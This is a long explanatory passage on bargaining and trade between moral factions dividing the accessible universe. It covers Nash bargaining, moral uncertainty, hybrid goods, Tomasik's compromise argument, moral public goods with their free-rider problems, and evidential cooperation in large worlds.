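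The scale used to compare the factions' values can matter more to a satiable faction than anything else in the bargain. Suppose the scales are chosen so that the first star is worth the same to both factions, on the grounds that a star full of happy people should count the same whoever wants it. The linear faction's maximum is then 10²² times the value of that star, while the satiable faction's is only twice its value. The sum of the two factions' scaled values is therefore largest when the satiable faction gets two fifths of one star. That gives it 29% of its maximum, which is less than it could expect from an even contest.

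In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies how civilisations too far apart to communicate might still cooperate. He similarly objects that maximising a sum of scaled values can leave a party worse off than having no deal. This can also happen with the 0-to-1 scale. A square-root faction with a 60% chance of winning the contest should refuse any share below 32.4%, but the largest sum gives it only 25%.

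Treutlein also shows that parties who want an efficient outcome must all act as if they were maximising the same weighted sum of their values. The Nash bargain, which gives the square-root faction one third, maximises a sum in which that faction's values count 1.15 times as much as the linear faction's. A bargaining rule sets the weights based on what the parties can gain from a deal, so nobody has to decide beforehand whose values are larger.

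### Bargaining before or after people are rich

A numerical example can illustrate Forethought's argument about bargaining early. The person described earlier, whose wants are nine tenths satiable and one tenth linear, bargains with a total utilitarian over the whole accessible universe under the Nash rule.

If the two factions bargain early, both start with nothing. About 10¹¹ stars give the faction with concave value 90% of its maximum. Beyond that, each further hundredth of the universe given to the concave faction raises its value by only a tenth of a percentage point and lowers the utilitarian's by a full point, so the product of their gains falls. The bargain maximizes that product, so the concave faction gets about 10¹¹ stars and the utilitarian gets almost everything.

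If they bargain late, each already has two galaxies that the other cannot take. Her satiable wants are met with or without a deal, so meeting them no longer counts as a gain. She can gain only 0.1y, and the product (1 − y) × 0.1y is largest when y is one half. She gets half the universe, which raises her from 90% to 95% of her maximum. The utilitarian drops from almost 100% to 50%.

The factor of 0.1 on her linear want does not change which split maximizes the product, so this weak want counts as much as the utilitarian's only want. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also unaffected by the factor, though it gives her 9% in the early bargain. If the two chose the split with the largest sum of values instead, timing would not matter as long as nobody rescaled the values after both had become rich.

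The utilitarian should therefore want to sign early, but she may prefer to wait. Waiting is better for her if the chance of ending up with nothing in the meantime is below about 5%. If she thinks the risk over the coming decades is higher, the early bargain is better for her too. The bargain would have to bind her after she is rich, when she would have a strong reason to renegotiate.

### One person who is unsure which view is right

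A single person can face the same problem if she is unsure which moral view is correct. Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to give away her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. She has to decide whether to give everything to global health or split the money between the two causes.

The most popular answer among philosophers who work on this is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option. To find its expected value, the person multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory, then adds the results. If the better charity under each theory does five times as much good per dollar as the other, by that theory's measure, the banker should give everything to health. This is a version of the largest-sum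 rule, and it needs a common scale for the two theories.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore what happens if the theories bargain instead. They use a Nash product in which each theory's gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in it. With two linear theories and a disagreement point of zero, the banker splits her money 60:40. It is unclear what the disagreement point should be, because the negotiation is imaginary and nothing actually happens if it fails. Candidates include the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery that gives each theory full control with probability equal to the person's credence in it.

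Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main worry about the split is that, when both theories are linear, the Nash rule rates dividing the budget 60:40 the same as a lottery that gives one theory the whole budget with 60% probability and the other the whole budget with 40%. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin. They suspect that either such people's theories are not linear or splitting is not better.

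They consider the reply that if many people each toss a coin, the total comes out as a split anyway, but they don't think the answer to one person's uncertainty should depend on what others do. The reply also wouldn't help with a single lottery for the whole accessible universe. But if each of 20 billion galaxies had a separate lottery, a theory with a 60% chance in each would get 12 billion galaxies, give or take about 70,000, which is very close to a 60/40 split. Lloyd proposes separate lotteries for resources that come in indivisible units.

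Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that the Nash rule's advice depends on which decisions are bargained over together. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which gives most weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives most weight to the killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, each theory determines the choice to which it gives more weight, and each scores 9 on a scale from −10 to 10 instead of an average of 0. The same would apply to factions that negotiated separately over the Milky Way and the distant galaxies. But a person cannot include every choice she will ever face in one negotiation, and the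 paper gives no principled way to decide which ones to include.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), the journal version of their paper, leaves open which approach is better.

Lloyd objects to the Nash rule because it gives a theory less influence for being averse to risk, and Lloyd sees no reason for this. If the banker has 60% credence in a health theory with square-root values, and her other theory is linear, the health theory gets only about half of the money when the disagreement point is a lottery for control, and three sevenths (43%) when it is zero.

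Lloyd instead gives each theory its own property. The health theory owns 60% of the money and the other theory owns 40%, and each can spend its share or trade with the other. In the banker's case, neither has anything to offer the other, so the split stays at 60:40 whatever the shapes of their value curves. The approach also covers theories that have no value function defined by gambles, because Lloyd sets the terms of trade using each theory's ranking of the possible deals.

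Kaczmarek and colleagues combine this kind of ownership with the Nash solution. In one of their examples, a donor is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours more births, and anti-natalism, which favours fewer. If half the money goes to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Both theories rank funding malaria nets above achieving nothing, so the bargain puts all the money into nets.

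Dividing the accessible universe by Nash bargaining from zero gives a very different result from letting each view start as the owner of a share. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a satiable view and 1% in total utilitarianism. If the two views bargain from zero, with their utilities raised to the powers 0.99 and 0.01 in the Nash product, the satiable view gets about 10¹² stars, or two galaxies, and total utilitarianism gets the other 20 billion galaxies. If each view starts with a share equal to its credence, total utilitarianism has 1% and must trade for the rest. The satiable view would give up nearly all of its galaxies for a very small improvement in the safety of the few it keeps, but if total utilitarianism can't offer one, it stays at 1%.

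Lloyd's theory gives no weight to how much is at stake on a moral view, though some people will think that total utilitarianism deserves more than 1% here for that reason. If a person moves her credence to a version of a theory on which everything matters a hundred times more, the theory's property stays the same. Lloyd defends this by denying that anyone can compare amounts of value across moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues count it as an advantage that a theory cannot dominate a person's decisions just because the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

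Lloyd's approach also bears on Wei Dai's question of whether linear theories should give way now that the universe looks small, as if they had traded away their influence in small universes beforehand. Lloyd discusses a person who gives two theories equal weight and has a 20% chance of receiving a second batch of resources. Before they know whether it will arrive, the theories agree to spend about 75% of that batch on what one of them prefers. If it does arrive, Lloyd thinks the person should ignore this agreement and spend about 55% on it, as the theories would have agreed had they known all along. He doesn't want her past ignorance to govern what she does now. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't hold linear theories to a bet on the size of the universe that she can now see they would have lost. Factions of different people cannot reason this way, because a bet between them is worth making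 only if the loser has to honor it.

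## Two linear views look for a use of resources that serves both

Two linear factions have much less to offer each other than a linear faction and a satiable one, because neither owns galaxies that it barely wants. Suppose one values bliss, the other values wisdom, and each owns half of the accessible universe. If each uses its own half, each gets 50% of its maximum value. If a galaxy is used for bliss instead of wisdom, one faction loses exactly as much as the other gains. On a graph with one faction's value along each axis, the possible outcomes form a straight line where the two values add up to 100%.

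Rules that maximise a sum of values can give bad results on such a line. The LessWrong post *Gains from trade* proposes scaling each side's values by how much it could gain from controlling the other's decisions, then maximising the sum. A reader replied that if two parties have linear values and one owns slightly more, this rule gives everything to the richer one. The richer party has slightly less to gain from controlling the other, so the scaling gives more weight to each unit of resources it receives. Another reader noted that if Alice is slightly richer than Carol, she should then refuse an offer that enriches them both but makes Carol the richer of the two.

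The two factions can both do better than they would by splitting the resources if they find a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores well on both views. Forethought gives the example of a shared society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

### When a hybrid pays

Let h be the fraction of its maximum value that each faction would get if the whole accessible universe went to the hybrid. If they instead split the universe evenly and each used its half for its own ends, each would get 1/2, so both gain from the hybrid if h is greater than 1/2. If h is 0.8, each goes from 50% to 80% of its maximum. Since h cannot exceed 1, the hybrid can at most double each faction's value.

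With N equal factions, each gets 1/N on its own, so a hybrid that serves them all pays if h is greater than 1/N. It multiplies each faction's value by hN, which is at most N. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a hedonist who makes a blissful society freer at little cost to pleasure, while a lover of freedom makes a free society more pleasant. Even if each achieved 99.999% of the possible value in both societies, they would only double what they had. A hundredfold gain would take a hybrid that was nearly optimal for 100 different value systems, and Forethought doesn't expect one to exist in most cases. (It expects larger gains from goods that everyone values a little.)

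A hybrid can also benefit every faction without making the future good. If 100 factions find one with h = 0.05, each does five times better than it would by using its own 1% of the resources separately, but still gets only 5% of its maximum.

The hybrid can help both sides even if it serves one better than the other. Suppose it achieves 90% of the maximum for bliss but only 30% for wisdom. The wisdom faction would refuse to put everything into it. But if 60% of the universe goes to the hybrid and the rest to pure wisdom, bliss gets 54% of its maximum and wisdom gets 58%. Mixtures like this can benefit both sides whenever the hybrid's two percentages add up to more than 100%.

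A linear faction with 1% of the universe can get almost everything from a satiable majority, but it gains far less from a hybrid with another linear view. Suppose the bliss faction has 1%, the wisdom faction has 99%, and h is 0.8. The wisdom faction loses a fifth of a galaxy's value when that galaxy goes to the hybrid instead of pure wisdom. The hybrid can therefore fill at most 5% of the universe before the wisdom faction would do better by keeping its own 99%, so the bliss faction gets at most 4% of its maximum.

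### Tomasik's argument for compromise

Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals for total control can often both do better by agreeing on a mixture of what they want. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would reduce that suffering even if it meant eliminating most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which will let the winner impose its values on the future. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and the odds are even, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

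Suppose they instead agree to get rid of 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that bigger animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations of wildlife that leave out the suffering. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

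Tomasik illustrates the argument with a production-possibilities curve, which economists use to show how much of one good an economy can make for each amount of another. Here the goods are the welfarists' value, W, and the ecologists' value, E. If the two sides fight, the expected result lies on the straight line W + E = 100, at a point that depends on their odds of winning. The best compromises lie on a curve that bulges above this line, such as E = 100 − W²/100, where the two sides can get about 62 each. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the Nash solution on this curve gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from fighting.

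Tomasik attributes the curve's bulge to diminishing returns to control, since each side can satisfy its most important concerns first. Linear views can produce the same bulge if the two sides give different relative weights to insects and other animals, so his argument can help linear factions too. Suppose insects account for 60% of the suffering in the wild and 40% of what the ecologists treasure. Suppose also that the welfarists' value is proportional to the share of suffering removed, and the ecologists' to the share of what they treasure that is preserved. Removing all the insects and keeping everything else then gives each side 60% of its maximum value. If insects accounted for 40% of both totals, removing them would give the welfarists 40% and the ecologists 60%, which is no better in expectation than a fight the welfarists have a 40% chance of winning.

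Tomasik agrees that linear factions with completely incompatible aims gain nothing from compromise. He imagines one faction that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. He then supposes that paperclips can fit inside a special kind of staple. The staple faction has no reason of its own to include paperclips, so it can ask for more resources in return.

Suppose the special staples are as good as any others and also provide a fifth of the paperclips that the same resources would yield if used only for paperclips. If the two factions bargain from what each expects from a fight, the Nash solution gives the staple faction 37.5% of the resources instead of a third, and the paperclip faction gets 70% of its maximum instead of two thirds.

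A hybrid is easier to find if one side mainly wants to prevent something. Tomasik considers learning algorithms that many factions might want to run but that have parts that suffer. Negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, could offer stars and planets to factions that switch to painless algorithms. If they and another faction each own half the universe, and switching would reduce that faction's output by 2%, the negative utilitarians could compensate it with about 2% of their own resources and prevent all such suffering in its half.

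### Why good hybrids may be rare

Forethought thinks large gains from trade are especially unlikely between views that are linear in resources and care equally about all times. If the best use of resources on each view is a very particular arrangement of matter, a compromise between the two arrangements probably won't achieve much more than letting each side use its own resources. For two equal factions to both do better than they would by splitting the resources, a hybrid must be worth more than half as much as the best use on each view. Forethought adds in a footnote that the vast majority of experiences are probably worth less than half as much per unit of resources as the best ones.

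Good hybrids could still exist. Suppose that on each view, one experience in a million scores above half, and that the two views' scores are unrelated. Then one in a trillion scores above half on both. There may be so many possible experiences that this still leaves plenty for a superintelligent AI to find. The case against hybrids is stronger if high scores on one view tend to rule out high scores on the other.

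Forethought describes how this could happen to hedonists and people who think wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences. Both groups now favour good physical health. But a life increasingly optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences left to satisfy. The two groups agree about the first improvements but disagree more as technology allows finer control.

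A simple model shows how much a hybrid could still achieve. Suppose a blissful being and a wise being take the same resources to make and run. A fraction c of those resources goes to things they both need, such as energy collectors and protection from damage, and the rest goes to bliss or wisdom. A being that is fully blissful and fully wise then needs c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c times as many resources as either. So h = 1/(2 − c) for two factions, and h = 1/(c + N(1 − c)) for N factions.

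| Shared part of the cost | h for two factions | Gain for two factions | Gain for 100 factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None | None |
| 50% | 67% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 91% | 1.8 times | 9 times |
| 99% | 99% | 2 times | 50 times |

The gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − c), however many factions take part. If half of the cost is shared, even a million factions can at most double their value. A faction that wants as much bliss as possible from its resources will try to cut every cost that doesn't produce bliss, and shared costs would be among the first it looked at. If it cuts them, c shrinks, and so does the gain from a hybrid.

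The model leaves out the most favourable possibility, that the same mental activity counts as both bliss and wisdom. If understanding something deeply is among the most pleasant experiences, h could be close to 1 without any shared overheads. But that would be lucky for these two views, and there is no general reason to expect it of others. Forethought says a mostly-great future through trade is plausible if the correct view is linear and unusually compatible with other common views, but thinks such compatibility between linear views is unlikely.

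### Similar views may gain less

People who nearly agree are not always the best trading partners. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is important but worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities at once, so no hybrid form of worship would satisfy them both. Each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia. For example, a temple in a protected forest could serve both her view and Annie's.

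People could disagree about bliss in the same way. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want to maximize total happiness minus suffering, may still disagree about which experiences are best. Forethought points out that they would also have to agree on what sizes and types of brain, or other physical structures, produce happiness most efficiently. If each wants to fill every galaxy with a different kind of mind, they compete for the same resources.

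When two views are similar, each side may get some value from what the other makes. Suppose each faction thinks the other's favourite use of resources is worth a fraction r of its own favourite. If they split the universe equally and don't trade, each gets (1 + r)/2 of its maximum. A hybrid is only worthwhile if it gives each side more than that, so the closer the two views are, the less they can gain from a hybrid. If r is 0.3, each side gets 65% of its maximum without a hybrid, and even a perfect hybrid would multiply that value by only about 1.5.

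Gains from trade can therefore be small whether the factions are close to their maximum or far below it. If r is 0.95, they have little to gain because each already has 97.5% of its maximum. If Annie and Bob each think the other's worship is worthless, r is zero and each is stuck at 50%. Linear factions will often be closer to Annie and Bob's position if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, the best uses of resources are many times better than almost all others.

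### Trading different kinds of resources

Factions without a hybrid can still trade if some resources are worth relatively more to one of them than to the other. Tomasik gives the example of a race between paperclip maximisers and a faction that wants flourishing minds. Because linear factions value a given chance of winning everything as highly as a guaranteed share of the same size, he treats each side as if it already owned a small universe. The paperclip maximisers need planets with iron and carbon to make steel, and the other faction needs stars to power its simulations, so both gain if they swap planets for stars.

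Suppose faction A values only rocky, habitable star systems, which make up 10% of all resources, and faction B values all resources equally. Each starts with half of everything, including half of the rocky systems. A trades all its other resources (45% of the total) for B's rocky systems (5% of the total). A then gets 100% of its maximum possible value and B gets 90%, up from 50% each.

A has no use for nine tenths of the universe, so it is almost as easy to satisfy as a satiable faction, even though neither faction's values are concave in the resources it wants. If A wanted 90% of all resources, the two factions would have much less to gain from a deal, since each could give up little that the other valued more. In general, if A values only a fraction q of all resources, the best deals raise the sum of the two factions' values from 100% to at most 200% minus q.

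*Stratified Utopia* argues that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each side the resources it cares about most. Starting from equal ownership, the Nash solution does so here, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution leaves a twentieth of the rocky systems with B, so that A gets 95% of its maximum and B gets 90.5%. B values those systems no more than any others, but it gets some of them under this rule because it could have held out for half.

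Time preference could allow an even better trade. Suppose A values resources linearly but discounts the future by 0.1% a century. A benefit a million years from now is then worth less than a ten-thousandth of the same benefit today. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so nearly everything A cares about will happen in or near the Milky Way. If B doesn't mind when good things happen, it can take the other galaxies, and each side gets almost 100% of its maximum, much as if A were satiable.

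The two could even share the Milky Way, with A using it first and B taking over later. *Stratified Utopia* prefers dividing space to dividing time, partly because a division in time means that someone will eventually tell the inhabitants their era is over. A faction that discounts the future might accept this when it signs the contract, but its descendants may object when they have to hand over the galaxy.

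Two linear factions have less reason to trade risks, because neither would give up expected resources to avoid a gamble. They gain from swapping safe galaxies for risky ones only if they disagree about the odds. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that a distant block of ten galaxies is free of aliens, and B thinks the chance is 60%. A then values the block at two safe galaxies and B values it at six, so if A owns it, both expect to gain by trading it for four. At least one of them is wrong about the odds, though, and Forethought expects that superintelligent advice may bring investors' expectations closer together, which would remove many such trades.

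The factions would probably exchange claims to galaxies rather than the galaxies themselves. Forethought mostly imagines bargaining before space settlement is widespread, when the parties can trade options and other contracts for resources that nobody has reached. Later, shipping goods across cosmic distances might take more resources than making them locally. A and B could agree before launch that A will get any rocky systems their ships discover.

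### If technology makes resources interchangeable

The swap of rocky systems works only if A cannot make what it wants from other resources. Suppose A can convert any other system into a habitable one, but the converted system is worth to A only a fraction m of a natural one with the same resources. If each faction owns half of everything and they use the Nash solution, the results are as follows.

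| Value of a converted system to A (m) | A's fraction of its maximum | B's fraction of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90% |
| 1% of a natural one | 92% | 90% |
| 10% | 62% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 52% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even inefficient conversion can spoil most of the trade. Other systems are nine times as plentiful as rocky ones, so converting them all at 10% efficiency could give A almost as much value as all the natural rocky systems do. A would then have a use for the resources it would otherwise have given to B.

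A's percentage falls because this technology raises its maximum, not because A is worse off. At 50% efficiency, A ends up with nearly three times the value it could have gotten from all the natural rocky systems. B is worse off, because its maximum stays the same while A turns from a trading partner into a competitor.

Forethought thinks differences over kinds of resources, location, timing and risk would probably matter at least as much in a technologically mature society as they do now. This is most convincing when people value a particular thing rather than what can be made from it. No technology can turn a distant galaxy into the solar system, and a copy of a beautiful region may be worthless to people who want to preserve the original. *Stratified Utopia* makes the same point about Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges, which religious people would not exchange for simulations or equivalent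 sites elsewhere. Time preference would also still matter, because ships cannot travel faster than light.

But these attachments are less common among the factions that most need a trade. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that values that scale linearly with resources also tend to weight all times equally and not to depend on what something is made of. Two factions with such values would both see a galaxy as a quantity of matter and energy, wherever it is. The essay adds that people who come to think in terms of fundamental physics may stop seeing the here and now as special, and their attachments to particular places could weaken too.

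Planets and stars may also become easier to substitute for each other if factions with enough energy can make whatever elements they need. Two patient linear factions would then want every galaxy for the same reason, and would be back on the straight line unless they found a hybrid use that served both. Each faction's success would depend almost entirely on its share before any trade, which is why Forethought treats the correct view's starting share as crucial if that view is linear.

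## A million galaxy owners and one good that all of them value

Factions with linear values that compete for the same galaxies can still gain a great deal from each other if they all care, even slightly, about one other good. In its 2026 article on moral public goods, Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulated copies of herself or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. She values both uses linearly, but she values her own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good and other people's copies not at all.

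Suppose each of the million owners values a galaxy full of copies of herself at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 0.001, whoever owns it. If the owners act separately, each makes copies and gets 1. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1,000.

More generally, suppose N owners with equal holdings each value the private good R times as much as the shared one. If they all switch to the shared good, each owner's value changes by a factor of N/R, so they all gain when N is greater than R. Each owner gives up one galaxy of copies regardless of how many take part, but every participant adds to the shared good that all of them value. If R is 1,000, nine hundred owners should keep their copies, because switching would reduce each owner's value from 1 to 0.9.

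The deal can fail when holdings are unequal. Someone who owns 2,000 of the million galaxies gets 2,000 units of value from filling them with copies, but only 1,000 if every owner switches to the good they all value. An owner gains from the switch only if she holds less than 1/R of the galaxies.

The shared good is in effect a very poor hybrid good that gives each owner only a thousandth of her maximum value. It would be useless to two factions, but a million owners can gain from it.

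Even after a thousandfold gain, each owner is far from a mostly-great future by her own standards. If she controlled all million galaxies, she would fill them with copies, so the trade takes her from a millionth of her maximum value to a thousandth. The trade most benefits someone who thinks the shared good is the best use of galaxies. By that person's standards, the future goes from almost worthless to almost perfect, although hardly any of the owners put that good first.

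### From poor relief to galaxies

A moral public good is something that many people value for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He thought people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not without that assurance. In 1969, the economists Hochman and Rodgers developed the point in "Pareto Optimal Redistribution", which is about transfers from rich to poor that benefit both.

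*Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020), the source of the term, describes a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble has 10,000 times a peasant's income and cares about herself as much as about all the peasants together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself, so giving away a dollar is worth only a hundredth as much to her as keeping it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to the peasants, each noble loses one dollar but the peasants gain a thousand, which she values ten times as much as the dollar she lost.

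A noble can therefore consistently refuse to give on her own and still vote for the tax. With N equal contributors, the concern for others needed to make someone give alone is N times the concern needed to make her support a joint contribution. In a large country, many people could fall between these two levels.

One objection to Christiano's account is that governments have made little effort to bind each other to foreign aid, though they sign treaties on pollution and weapons. If voters wanted to relieve distant poverty together, one might expect more such effort. Christiano replied that international cooperation is weak on most subjects, so its weakness on aid is only slight evidence against his account, but he agreed that Americans don't want to spend very much on aid. The exchange doesn't settle whether most people have even the weak shared concern that the argument needs.

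### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's fuller model is the one in which a rich person spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on copies of herself, now with a term for the shared good. Each person's value is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x and y are her spending on basic and private goods, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. There is $100 trillion to spend, held either by one dictator or by 10 billion people with $10,000 each.

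| | Basic goods | Private goods | Shared good | Value to each person with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | $400 | almost $100 trillion | 0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

After the first $400, another dollar adds 0.025 if the dictator spends it on private goods but only 5 × 10⁻¹² if she spends it on the shared good, so she never buys the shared good. Uncoordinated people face the same choice and don't buy it either.

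If people coordinate by matching each other's spending on the shared good, each dollar one person spends on it results in $10 billion of spending. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar spent on the private good. Once she has spent x dollars on basic goods, another dollar spent on them adds 1/(2√x), which falls below 0.05 after the first $100, so she puts the other $9,900 into the shared good.

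So spreading wealth among 10 billion people helps the shared good only if they can also act together. At least 5 billion people have to share the wealth and take part, because the private good in this example is worth 5 billion times as much per dollar as the shared one. Forethought thinks real ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible, so the shared good might need only a few thousand powerful people, or it might need most of humanity.

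The gain in this model is also modest. Cooperation raises a person's value from 260 to 505, which is not quite double, because the number of people is only twice the ratio. With the same population and a ratio of a thousand, cooperation would multiply value by millions.

### Why each owner would rather not pay

Each galaxy owner does best if everyone else switches and she doesn't. She then gets 1 from her own copies and 999.999 from the other galaxies, for a total of 1,000.999, slightly more than the 1,000 she would get by switching too. Every other owner can reason the same way, and if they all do, no one switches and each gets 1.

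The temptation to stay out of the scheme is stronger in the fuller model, where one person who stays out while everyone else cooperates gets 755 instead of 505. If 6 billion people cooperate and 4 billion don't, the cooperators get about 308 each, which is still more than 260. But the others get about 552 each, which is more than the 505 each person gets when everyone cooperates.

Providers of some public goods can exclude people who don't pay. Harbour fees, for example, may once have paid for lighthouses, because a ship had to enter the harbour to get the full benefit. A moral public good can't be funded this way, because anyone who wants happy civilisations to exist gets what she wants as soon as they exist, whether or not she helped pay for them.

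Forethought favours taxation as the remedy. In the fuller model, all 10 billion people would vote for a tax of $9,900 each to pay for the shared good, and all of them would evade it if they could. Taxes also take money from people who don't value what the government buys, and a good that only a minority values may get no funding. Forethought still concludes that the best prospect is to spread power widely under one government, or a few, that can tax. This conclusion counts against a future of millions of independent states and against giving owners absolute control of their galaxies.

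Social pressure is a weaker remedy. Friedman thought it could be enough in small communities but much less so in large, impersonal ones. Forethought agrees, putting the limit at hundreds or thousands of people. It adds that norms may form around arbitrary goals and are hard to renegotiate if they demand too much or punish too harshly.

### Contracts that nobody has to sign

Voluntary contracts would avoid taxing people for things they don't want. An assurance contract commits each signatory to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal or mistake prevents the contract from taking effect. A 90% threshold allows for some missing signatures, so each person is tempted to leave the signing to others.

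Forethought calculates how strong this temptation is. Suppose N people each value a dollar of the shared good at m times a dollar of their own private good. If at least a fraction q of them sign, each signatory pays $1 and the contract spends qN dollars on the shared good, which is worth mqN to everyone. A signature makes a difference only if exactly qN − 1 others have signed. Let X be the number of others who sign. A person is indifferent between signing and not signing when

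Pr(X = qN − 1) × (mqN − 1) = Pr(X ≥ qN).

The left side is the chance that her signature is decisive, multiplied by what she gains if it is. The right side is the chance that she pays a dollar for nothing.

With 1,000 people, m at 1% and a 90% threshold, each person would pay $1 for a benefit worth $9. In equilibrium each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time. With 100 million people and m at 0.1%, it succeeds 99% of the time. But if m is 0.001%, it almost always fails, even though it would give each signatory $900 of value for $1. (Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%, though solving its equation gives about 0.1%.)

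These results assume that everyone signs with the same probability. There are also equilibria in which exactly 90% of owners sign, each signer knowing that the deal fails without her. Someone would have to decide which owners make up the 90%, and the contract would then be as fragile as the unanimous one.

Other designs have related problems. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a little if the deal fails, but this doesn't stop people from free-riding in the hope that it succeeds without them. Quadratic funding matches people's donations, so it needs an outside source of money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that some classes of one-shot schemes cannot guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Schemes with several rounds, in which people see who has paid so far, may do better, but Forethought has looked at them less.

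Advanced technology could make free-riding worse. If people can edit their own values, someone who expects such a contract could stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would then have no reason to include her, and the others would fund what she originally wanted. If everyone does this, nobody is left to fund the good. The organiser could announce in advance that the offer will go to everyone who ever cared, but people could try to change their values before the announcement. Superintelligent AI might make promises binding and negotiation easy without solving this problem.

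### Cooperation without contact

An owner would not free-ride if she knew the others would do whatever she did. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld introduced evidential cooperation in large worlds, which applies the same reasoning to beings who can never meet.

The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and since neither player's choice can affect the other's, it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It recommends cooperating, because exact copies will choose alike, so one player's cooperation is evidence that both will cooperate.

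The resemblance can also be looser. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction by Chi Nguyen and others, gives the example of a near-copy whose shoes are a different colour. The shoes don't affect how the near-copy reasons, so its choice still very probably matches the original's. The match weakens as the differences grow, but it may not vanish.

The universe may extend far beyond the accessible part, perhaps without end, and there may be other universes or other branches of quantum reality. If so, a vast number of beings may face a choice like a galaxy owner's and reason about it in a similar way, which makes her choice evidence about theirs. If she makes copies of herself, many of those beings are probably serving their own private wants too, which is worth nothing to her, but if she chooses the shared good, many of them are probably producing something she values.

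She should switch if the beings who share her concern for the shared good outnumber those who share her private wants, including herself, by a factor of more than R. Both counts weight each being by how strongly their choice correlates with hers. The dictator in the fuller model has an R of 5 billion, so if nobody else shares her private wants, she needs 500 billion equally powerful beings who share her concern for the shared good and whose choices each have a 1% correlation with hers. That is a tiny number in a large enough universe, and Forethought suggests that each dollar given up could yield more than $10³⁰ of the shared good.

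This mechanism works without a tax or a wide distribution of power. An owner can't expect to free-ride, because deciding to do so is evidence that the others are doing the same.

### Doubts about evidential cooperation

Many philosophers reject the decision theory behind it. David Lewis objected in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reply that someone judging how well an act would go should consider only worlds in which she performs it, and should take into account what the past is likely to be in those worlds.

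Examples support both sides. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a companion piece that answers objections, cites a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A person must choose between two bets on whether the past has caused her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if it has and loses $1 if it hasn't. The second wins $1 if it has and loses $10 if it hasn't. Causal decision theory favours the first bet because it pays more in either case, but anyone who takes that bet can be confident of losing $1, while anyone who takes the second can be confident of winning $1.

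In an opposing example, one condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, which is absurd. Its defenders answer that a person already feels the desire to smoke, so the choice gives no further evidence of the condition.

MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that even a small credence in evidential decision theory should usually determine how a person acts, because much more is at stake if the theory is correct. Someone who finds the theory absurd can reasonably distrust an argument that bases everything she does on a tiny credence. The argument has more force for someone seriously torn between the theory and its rivals.

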